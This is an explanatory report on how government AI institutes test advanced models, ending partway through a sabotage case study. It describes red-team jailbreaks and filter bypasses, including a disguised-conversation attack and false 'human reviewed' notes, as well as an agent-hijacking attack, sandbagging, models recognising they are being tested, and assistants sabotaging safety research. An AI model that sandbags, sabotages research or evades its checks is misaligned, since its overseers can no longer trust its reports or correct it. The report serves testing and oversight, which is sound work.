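# How government AI standards bodies use alignment and evaluation research

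## The government bodies that test AI and write standards for it

Several governments run institutes that test advanced AI models, the trained programs at the core of products such as ChatGPT, and publish advice on how others should test them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a centre inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), both dating from November 2023, have published the most. The European Union has an AI Office that can test models under EU law, and Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France, Australia and Kenya belong to the same international network. Many of the methods these bodies use began in a small research field that studies whether AI systems do what people want and whether people can tell when they don't.

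### Basic terms

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its developers and users intend. A builder asked to get rid of a damp patch can mend the leaking pipe, as the homeowner intends, or just paint over the stain, and for some weeks the wall will look the same either way. AI developers face a similar problem because training rewards a model for output that looks good to whoever grades it. Alignment research studies how to build systems that do what people intend, and how to check that they have done so.

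An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes a simple example. Institute staff and government colleagues wrote requests for technical help with crimes, including one for advice on embezzling from a company without alerting its auditors. They reworded these to create many more requests, then gave them to a range of models. A language model graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. Many substantial answers would suggest that a model's safeguards, the measures its developer adds to stop misuse, are weak. The institute acknowledged that the test covered little, since it used only text, made one request at a time and recorded only whether the model complied.

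AI researchers distinguish capability evaluations, which test what a model is able to do, from alignment evaluations, which test what it tends to do. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, UK AI Security Institute researchers built a test of whether an AI system could copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) out of a computer system while doing a legitimate job, without a monitoring model detecting it. A high score means that the system could steal the weights undetected, but doesn't show whether it would try.

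Guidance is advice that a public body publishes and nobody has to follow, like the advice to eat five portions of fruit and vegetables a day. A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards organisation has approved. For example, an international standard sets the size of A4 paper at 210 by 297 millimetres, so paper from any mill fits any office printer. Following a formal standard is also voluntary, unless a buyer writes it into a contract or a legislature writes it into law.

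### Measurement, standards and regulation

NIST is the part of the US Department of Commerce responsible for measurement. It calibrates instruments, keeps official time and sells reference materials. One of these is peanut butter whose composition its chemists have already measured, so that food laboratories can test it with their own equipment and see how far off their readings are.

AI test results have been hard to compare and verify. Two laboratories can test the same model on the same benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and report different scores because one allowed more attempts or marked more leniently. Companies also ran most of the tests on the most advanced models themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results, as ministers complained in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

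NIST was working on AI well before it had an institute for it. Its web page now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) covers work ranging from research and testing to guidelines and standards. In January 2023 NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations managing the risks of their AI systems. That October, an executive order gave the agency several tasks, which NIST (2023) listed in a call for outside collaborators. They included a companion to the framework for generative AI, advice on watermarking, guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI can do, and test environments. The new US institute was to do much of this work. So AI testing came to NIST, a measurement agency, largely because its framework already called for better tests and it had long worked with companies on technical questions.

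British ministers argued instead that a public body was needed because only a government can run tests that touch on national security and require very sensitive knowledge. They also wanted evaluations free of commercial pressure.

Neither government set up a regulator. Car safety is a rough parallel. A crash laboratory drives a car into a barrier and records what happens to the dummies. A standards committee sets the speed and the type of barrier so that different laboratories get comparable results, and a regulator can keep the car off the market. AI institutes test models, as the laboratory tests cars. Standards organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), or CEN and CENELEC in Europe, bring together experts from their member countries to negotiate the text of a standard, but don't test models. A regulator can use its powers under a statute to demand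 documents or impose penalties without the company's consent.

NIST's AI staff write guidance and help industry develop voluntary standards, but NIST cannot issue an ISO standard on its own because ISO's members must vote to approve it.

The UK government said its institute would not regulate AI, designate any system as safe, or be responsible for decisions to release a model. Ministers also cautioned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities or to establish that its safeguards work. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a certificate based on it would imply more than the tester knows.

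### The British and American bodies

UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small government team that started work in the summer of 2023. The prime minister launched the institute on 2 November that year, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the change as putting the taskforce on a permanent footing. The institute was first based in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By February 2024, according to the UK AI Security Institute's timeline, it had begun testing models before their public release, known as pre-deployment testing.

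The founding paper named four areas for the institute's early tests. One was "dual-use" capabilities, which are skills with both useful and harmful uses, such as chemistry or hacking. Another was harm to society through problems such as bias and manipulation. The other two were the strength of safeguards and the chance that people could lose control of an AI system that deceived them or copied itself.

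On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change. The announcement also ruled out a focus on bias, which narrowed the institute's stated scope. The research agenda published in May covers hacking, dual-use science, crime, autonomous systems, the resilience of society and the use of AI to manipulate people.

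All of this testing depends on companies' consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relies on goodwill. A day later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access second among ten gaps.

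The American body has had three names since 2023. Officials announced it as the US AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit on 1 November 2023, the day before the British launch. NIST invited companies, universities and other groups to join the institute's consortium in return for contributing expertise, models, data or facilities. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed inside NIST. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

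The latest name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The term can mislead newcomers because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far outperform people at almost everything, while American official documents now use it for AI in general, including ordinary systems.

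The centre's tasks changed little when it was last renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats almost word for word the task list in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which created CAISI, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre writes guidelines and helps industry with voluntary standards. It leads unclassified tests for AI abilities that may endanger national security, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and compares American systems with those of rival countries. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody could trigger later. It works with defence, energy and intelligence agencies on methods and represents American interests abroad.

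The centre reports directly to NIST's director and has six teams. One tests models' hacking ability, another tests their abilities in chemistry and biology, and the partnerships team manages agreements with companies and works with standards organisations. Like its British counterpart, the centre relies on developers' consent. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* says developers submit their most capable models for testing before release "on a voluntary basis".

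### The European Union and the other national institutes

The EU AI Office differs in that it does the work of both a regulator and a testing institute. The European Commission created it in early 2024, within its department for digital policy, to apply the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate these models without the developer's consent and to fine companies that break the rules. The Office still needs outside help with the science, and the nonprofit METR has a contract to support its methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

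Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. That year, Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. South Korea's opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded institute for electronics and telecommunications research. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also provides for an AI safety institute.

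The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened under the federal industry ministry in the same month as the Korean one. UK AISI had announced a partnership with it by May 2024, before it formally started work. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), created in January 2025, brings together existing public laboratories and agencies. Australia announced an institute within its industry department in November 2025. Like the British and American bodies, the Japanese, Singaporean, Canadian, French and Australian institutes test models that anyone can obtain, or other models with the developer's agreement.

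### The International Network

Ten governments and institutions launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some had no dedicated institute at the time, and the founders described themselves as safety institutes and "government mandated offices".

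The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) names four kinds of joint work. Members would advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the results. They would develop common practices for testing, perhaps through joint exercises, and look for shared ways to interpret test results. They also promised to include countries at all levels of development. The statement qualifies each of these plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", which suits a forum that cannot bind its members.

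Members met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and confirmed the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members stayed the same. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the United Kingdom had become the network's coordinator.

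The Network's work since then fits its new name. In February 2026 it issued a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American centre said that the consensus reflected many of its own efforts. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a fuller guide to best practice that followed at a meeting in Seoul in July. The guide is mainly for testers outside government and aims partly to make results from different testers comparable.

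Three of the smaller institutes published papers on open problems at about the same time. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI product, since most tests cover only the model inside it. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as they safely can, and hold back details that would help an attacker or spoil a test for later use. France's INESIA advised testers short of time and money to settle first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

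### From a research idea to a rule

Governments share this work with independent evaluators, which are research groups outside both the state and the AI companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began by measuring what AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, can do, from small code edits to AI research. More recently it has studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It accepts no funding from AI companies but makes heavy use of free access to their models. METR belongs to the NIST consortium and is a partner of UK AISI, which is one of its funders. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, focuses on deceptive behaviour by models.

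AI companies and governments can adopt ideas from these groups. METR worked out an early version of a scheme in which a developer plans its safeguards in advance and adds them as tests show growing capability, and many AI companies have since adopted similar policies. Ideas go through more steps to reach government work. A researcher thinks of something worth measuring, and an institute or an independent evaluator turns it into a test. As evaluators gather results from models and learn what goes wrong in testing, a public body writes guidance on how to run such tests. A standards organisation may then adopt the method as a formal standard, or a legislature may make it a legal duty. UK AISI refers to this process when it says it wants to "distil key research findings into best practices, standards, and protocols".

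Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help, have moved from research plans to draft government guidance. They address a weakness of question-and-answer tests, since a model may know a great deal about cyberattacks and still be of little use to a beginner who wants to carry one out. In its research agenda, UK AISI planned to measure the gap in performance between relatively unskilled people attempting hacking tasks with AI models and others with only the internet. In the United States, NIST has since drafted guidance, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and asked for public comments by 22 February 2027. The final version will be voluntary unless a law or contract requires such studies.

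The EU's AI Act placed duties on the developers of the most advanced models while the science of testing those models was still at an early stage, and the AI Office has had to look for tests good enough to enforce those duties.

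## How an institute tests a model, from access to result

In autumn 2024, the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before its release on 22 October. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their methods a month later, in enough detail for outsiders to follow the whole process. The model is long out of date, but institutes still follow much the same steps in a capability evaluation, and UK AISI's hacking tests show most of them clearly.

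### Getting access

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, since its developer has published the weights. A closed model is available only through interfaces that its developer controls, so an institute that wants to test one before release has to ask the developer for access. Anthropic let UK AISI test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which later became CAISI. Tech Monitor reported that US AISI would work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

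In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let CAISI evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memorandums of understanding, which record what both sides intend but usually don't bind them as a contract would. UK AISI announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

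Under these agreements, developers still choose whether to take part and how much of a system to open up, and they alone decide whether to release it. When UK AISI first set out its approach, techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, noted that the institute meant its tests as early warnings of harm.

How much an institute can find depends heavily on how much access the developer gives it. In 2025 Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with documents on how the safeguards worked and a list of known weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers could also see the scores that the company's filters gave to each message, so they could tell whether a new attack was getting closer to working. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI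 and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for UK AISI, including prototypes of safeguards and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections during testing so that the institute could test the others separately.

The unprotected versions also matter for capability evaluations, because if a model refuses to attack a practice server, the tester can't tell whether it could have broken in.

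### Choosing what to test

UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* set two conditions for the harms the institute would study first. The risk had to be significant and plausible, and the institute or a partner had to have the relevant expertise. The institute chose which models to test by estimating how likely they were to have harmful capabilities.

The two institutes chose four areas to test in the upgraded Sonnet: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of safeguards. Each area is too broad to test directly, so UK AISI divided hacking into nine kinds of skill, such as finding flaws in software, moving through a network and planning a long attack. It tested six of them, leaving out tricking people into giving access, writing malicious code, and knowledge of critical national infrastructure. Officials could therefore have learned little from a high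 score about whether the model could help a fraudster trick an employee into revealing a password. UK AISI thought that studies with human participants might suit that question better than automated tests.

### Building the tasks

UK AISI borrowed the format of its hacking tasks from competitions that security specialists hold for practice and sport. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the organiser hides a string of random characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the contestant has to break in to read it. Marking is simple because a contestant either produces the flag or doesn't.

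The institute used 47 challenges. It adapted 15 from a public competition, which came with records of human contestants' results. Security experts inside and outside the institute wrote the other 32 privately. Private tasks can imitate a particular kind of attack that worries officials, and a model is less likely to have seen the answers in its training data. The default instructions contained little information. In one prompt, the institute told the model only that the flag was at a certain web address and asked whether the model could find it.

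Experts then rated each task by the skill a person would need to solve it. Level 1 meant a technical person with little knowledge of security, such as a software engineer. Level 2 meant an apprentice with one to three years in the field, and level 6 meant a well-resourced state. Most tasks were at levels 1 and 2, a few were at 3 and 4, and none were higher, so the test could not have measured skill at the level of a state.

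UK AISI adapted just over half of its 14 families of software and AI development tasks from METR, an independent research group. In one task, the model had to write an efficient program that removes duplicates from a large dataset, which would take an expert about six hours. METR had also timed human experts on many of the tasks, with times ranging from five minutes to 20 hours. The longer tasks let the institute test whether a model could keep a project going, which short questions can't show.

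US AISI relied on public benchmarks. It used Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions, LAB-Bench for biology, and MLAgentBench, in which a model has to improve another machine learning model. The institute had to adapt all of them. It fixed bugs in some Cybench challenges and dropped four of the 13 MLAgentBench tasks because they came with little or no starting code.

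### Running the model and bringing out its best

A language model only produces text, so testers need extra software to let it act. In the joint test, that software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed a command. The software ran the command inside a sandbox, a sealed-off practice computer, added the output to the record and prompted the model again, until the model finished or ran out of steps. This loop, called ReAct, and the idea for the model's file-editing tool both came from published AI research.

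UK AISI released its own testing platform, Inspect, as open-source software in the spring of 2024, so outside researchers and other governments could use it. Inspect handles the prompts, the tools, the exchanges with the model and, where needed, grading by another model. In November 2024 UK AISI also published dozens of ready-made evaluations for the platform. US AISI adapted both Cybench and MLAgentBench to Inspect for the joint test, and CAISI was still using Inspect's built-in agent for its tests in 2026. A shared platform removes one reason why two laboratories get different results, since both can run the same agent.

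Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that better prompts and outside tools can raise a model's performance after training, so a careless tester will underestimate it. Users will have months to find techniques that the tester missed.

In the joint test, staff first ran the model on practice tasks and read the results to see what was limiting its performance. They then adjusted the prompts and practice environments before running the full test. UK AISI used separate hacking challenges for practice and scoring, so the model wasn't scored on the challenges used to prepare it.

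Tools alone could change how the model compared with human experts. US AISI gave the model 600 multiple-choice questions on DNA and protein sequences. Without tools, it did significantly worse than the experts, who had used tools themselves. With a programming environment and some standard biology software, it did slightly better than the experts. The same tools had no clear effect on its answers to 33 questions about cloning DNA.

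Testers can also bring out a model's ability by allowing several attempts. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, and try again if it hasn't. Testers therefore report "pass@10", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts, alongside "pass@1", its average success in a single attempt. If attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 20%, a model has about an 89% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts.

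Repeated attempts raise a model's score less when tasks vary in difficulty. On Cybench, the upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 26.5% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard, ten attempts would have raised that to about 95%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) was only 32.5%. It solved many of the easy challenges every time and never solved most of the others, so repetition helped only with the few in between.

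UK AISI also had a tester help the model with three tasks it had failed alone, to find out how much help it needed. One task required the model to exploit three flaws in a system. It consistently found two, but even with hints it showed no sign of managing the core of the task, exploiting a weakness in the encryption. On another task, the tester gave the model the right strategy and part of the code, but the model still could not write a working attack. This testing takes more staff time than automated testing, but many real attackers would work with a model this way.

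### Scoring and comparing

Software scored the hacking tasks by checking for the flag. UK AISI staff then looked for cases where the model had found the flag but gave it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous, and counted these as correct. US AISI scored MLAgentBench on a scale, because a machine learning model can improve by a little or a lot. It set 0% at the performance of a simple starting solution and 100% at the best human result on public leaderboards, where one existed. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% on this scale.

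Both institutes ran the same tests on older models, including Sonnet's previous version and OpenAI's GPT-4o, because a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. The older models had been public for months, so officials had some idea of what people could do with them. The table gives UK AISI's results for hacking, measured as pass@10.

| Difficulty | Number of tasks | Upgraded Sonnet | Previous Sonnet | GPT-4o |
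|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 29 | 90% | 82% | 52% |
| Apprentice | 14 | 36% | 29% | 0% |

The new Sonnet solved only one more of the 14 apprentice-level tasks than the old one. On Cybench, the new model solved 13 of 40 challenges and the best of the older models solved 14, a difference US AISI judged smaller than the measurement error. The institutes had also tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnet models, which could have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage.

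Cybench also records how long the fastest team in each competition took to solve each challenge, which allows a comparison with humans. None of the four models solved a challenge that had taken that team more than 75 minutes. The comparison is rough, as US AISI acknowledged, because people who enter such competitions are not typical.

### Reporting the result

US AISI and UK AISI shared their first findings with Anthropic before it released the model. Four weeks after the release, they published the technical report and a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. UK AISI withheld its biology results. Both institutes warned against treating the findings as a judgment on whether the model was safe or fit for release.

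Institutes also share their findings with governments. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI systems are. The institute has also shared work on defending against AI-assisted hacking with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security. Sometimes the public learns about a test mainly from the developer, which may summarise the institute's findings in the safety report it issues with a new model.

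### The test of GPT-5.5

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to OpenAI, the institute had received the version intended for launch and another that refused fewer requests about hacking. GPT-5.5 solved all of the institute's hacking tasks below expert level, but by then these easier tasks were already no longer useful for comparing good models.

On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had a pass@5 score of 90.5% (±12.9 points), the highest UK AISI had recorded. GPT-5.4 had scored 71.4% (±19.8 points), so the two ranges overlap. UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on these tasks, but said its lead was within the margin of error.

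The institute also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses that an attacker must find and exploit in order. One, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. OpenAI's two previous models had never completed it, and the best result for any model at that time was three in ten. GPT-5.5 failed on another range, which simulated an industrial control system.

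UK AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself, once someone had given it a way in. The test network had no defenders and lacked much of the security software that real companies use. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can complete such an attack but gives only a rough idea of how often it would.

CAISI tested the same model and came away with a somewhat different impression. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on CAISI's hacking challenges and on a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities. But when CAISI's specialists worked with the model directly, they saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from earlier that year. Both findings can be true because a model can become more reliable at set tasks without offering much new to an expert who already knows how to do them.

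### Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3

In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because the model is open-weight, CAISI did not need an agreement with DeepSeek. It ran the model on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To rule out a faulty installation, it first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on a set of graduate-level science questions.

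CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to the overall set beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two of the nine were not public. One of these, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in a different programming language.

To combine the results, CAISI treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the model's chance of success was 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). This is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises towards one as ability increases. CAISI then fitted these values to all the scores and converted the abilities to a points scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800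 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's estimated odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5.5 on graduate-level science questions (90% and 96%), but much lower on PortBench (44% and 78%) and CAISI's hacking challenges (32% and 71%). A developer might choose benchmarks on which its model does well, or public questions might have been in a model's training data. CAISI's comparison can't fully separate these explanations, but either would give governments a reason to keep some tests private.

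The "eight months" figure also depends on what the tester measures. UK AISI put V4 Pro about five months behind the best closed models on its narrow hacking tasks. But on "The Last Ones", V4 Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even then. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the set-up probably understated open models' abilities slightly, because the institute had made no special effort to get the best out of them.

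Price also complicates the comparison. UK AISI limited every model to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per range run. At advertised prices, a run of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore run V4 Pro, the weaker model, about 70 times, which a test with equal token limits doesn't take into account.

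In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their first results a week after the model's launch, before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model had to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, which the leading models reached in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

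On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the range in one of ten attempts, as GPT-5.5 had done three months earlier. By July the best closed models were completing it in six or seven of ten attempts. Open models were therefore still much less reliable, though at least one could now sometimes complete a range that only a few closed models had completed in the spring.

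The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards for this comparison so that refusals would not lower the models' scores. The public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so an ordinary user could access a larger share of its hacking ability than of the American models'.

### What developers changed after testing

In the 2024 test, Sonnet's safeguards were easy to get round. UK AISI reused a jailbreak (a prompt designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse) that it had developed against the previous version. Unchanged, the jailbreak worked on 78% of harmful requests from a public set at the first attempt, and on 98% within five attempts.

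The companies have since described several repairs. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. Its testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone remotely control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

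Over the same summer, UK AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them in response. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change its products or how it enforced its rules, and others led it to retrain the filters. By the end, according to OpenAI, beating the whole system took sophisticated techniques, and developing such an attack set off so many warnings that the company would probably have banned an ordinary user before they succeeded.

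Anthropic made a larger change, restructuring its safeguards to deal with a whole class of jailbreaks. Government testers had devised one that disguised entire conversations so that the company's filters missed them, and blocking only that one would have left similar attacks possible. The testers had also found that the filters let harmful messages through if a note falsely claimed that a human had reviewed them, and Anthropic patched that weakness.

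These accounts come mostly from the companies, which had reason to present the work as a success. The institutes support them in outline. CAISI (2025) attributed the improvements to its research and evaluations, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had given it in-depth access. The companies report changing their safeguards and the security of their products, but none of the accounts describes a company delaying or cancelling a release because of a government test.

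Later tests also show that such repairs can be provisional. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but it misconfigured the version it gave UK AISI, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked. For its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and said it would reproduce, fix and retest any reported after launch.

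### Why a low score proves little

A capability evaluation establishes only a minimum for what a model can do. When a model breaks into a practice network, the tester knows it can do so. When it fails, it may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it the wrong tools or too little time.

In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI had little time to test the model before its release, and they expected users to find better techniques than theirs for improving its performance and getting round its safeguards. UK AISI had tried only one agent design for hacking, and its first version of a programming tool had kept timing out. Scores rose once staff fixed the tool, which suggested that other improvements were possible. The institutes planned longer tests after release, without a launch deadline.

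The amount of computing power allowed in a test matters more than it once seemed to. In the 2024 Cybench test, cutting the maximum run from 100 messages to 50 lowered Sonnet's score by less than one percentage point, and US AISI thought that longer runs might bring only modest gains. For GPT-5.5, UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a narrow task and 100 million for a range, and performance was still improving at those limits. UK AISI has since found that higher limits change which tasks a model can solve and even how fast AI appears to be progressing. Rising scores therefore partly reflect how much computing power testers allowed.

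Other errors push scores up. A model may have seen a public task, with its solution, during training. UK AISI compared Sonnet's results on public and private challenges in 2024 and found slightly lower scores on the private ones, but it had too few tasks to say why. In July 2026 it reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. If a model gets the flag through a shortcut that the task's author overlooked, it hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure. Testers have to read the record of an attempt to find such shortcuts, and at 50 million tokens per attempt they need software to help.

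Success in a simulated network can also mislead. The simulated network "The Last Ones" always contains a route to the goal and has no defenders watching for intruders. A real company's network may have no such route, and its defenders may stop an attacker who sets off an alarm. Results from a simulated network can therefore overstate what a model would achieve against a well-defended target, even when they understate what it could do with more computing power.

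All of these tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognised a test and held back would also get a low score, and a bigger budget or better tools might not reveal that it had held back.

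## How alignment research becomes a test of behaviour

In an alignment evaluation, the tester gives a model the means and an opportunity to misbehave, then records what it does.

### Why conduct is harder to test than ability

Good behaviour in an alignment evaluation doesn't prove that a model is aligned, whereas a single success in a capability evaluation can prove that it has the capability. A model that behaves well may be reliable, but the scenario may also have given it no real incentive to misbehave, the grader may have missed something, or the model may have noticed that it was being tested. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025, calls alignment evaluation "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what models can do.

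Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the staff's first countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can learn this much about its surroundings could probably also work out that it is being tested.

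Misconduct may also be too rare to show up in tests. A model that spoiled one task in a thousand could pass hundreds of tests and still do damage at a company that gave it thousands of tasks a day.

### From research ideas to scenarios

Alignment researchers have long worried that training could give a model a goal that its developers didn't intend and don't know about. Nobody can yet reliably detect such a goal from a model's weights, so testers have to work out what a model with that goal would do. UK AISI considered a model that had learned to preserve its own abilities or those of its successors. Such a model would have a reason to sabotage research meant to change it. The institute could therefore ask a model to help with such research and check its work for sabotage.

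Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is hard to score because it looks like ordinary failure. In December 2025 UK AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that compared ten ways of detecting it. In such a game, one team prepares models, some of which underperform on purpose, and another team tries to identify the ones that do. A detection method that works in the game may still be hard to trust outside it, because the game's organisers know the right answers and a government tester with a new commercial model doesn't.

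Sabotage suits a test better because the tester sets the task and can describe in advance what good work, poor work and deliberate sabotage would look like. Much of what UK AISI needed for such a test already existed. Earlier papers, including Joe Benton and colleagues' *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), had described the threat, and Anthropic had released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI models to act out scenarios for another model. UK AISI mainly added a more realistic set-up and a large, systematic set of scenarios.

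UK AISI has published more of this work than CAISI, its American counterpart. The CAISI tests described above covered capabilities, security flaws and safeguards, and alignment isn't on the centre's official task list. The closest task on that list is searching for backdoors in foreign systems, but alignment evaluations also cover bad behaviour that nobody planted.

### The sabotage case study

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Companies already use models for research, and an assistant that secretly sabotaged safety work could make later models less safe without anyone knowing why. The team tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.

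Every scenario asked the assistant to change, improve or monitor an AI model, and the team built the scenarios by varying four things:

- **The purpose of the research.** Some purposes were sensitive, such as making a model less inclined to protect itself, changing its values, or stopping it from reporting wrongdoing where there was none. Others were routine, such as improving its mathematics.
- **The job.** The assistant might have to write training examples, summarise experiments or choose a monitor for a live product.
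- **The model under study.** This was either the assistant itself or a different model.
- **The working arrangement.** The assistant either worked alone or helped a user.

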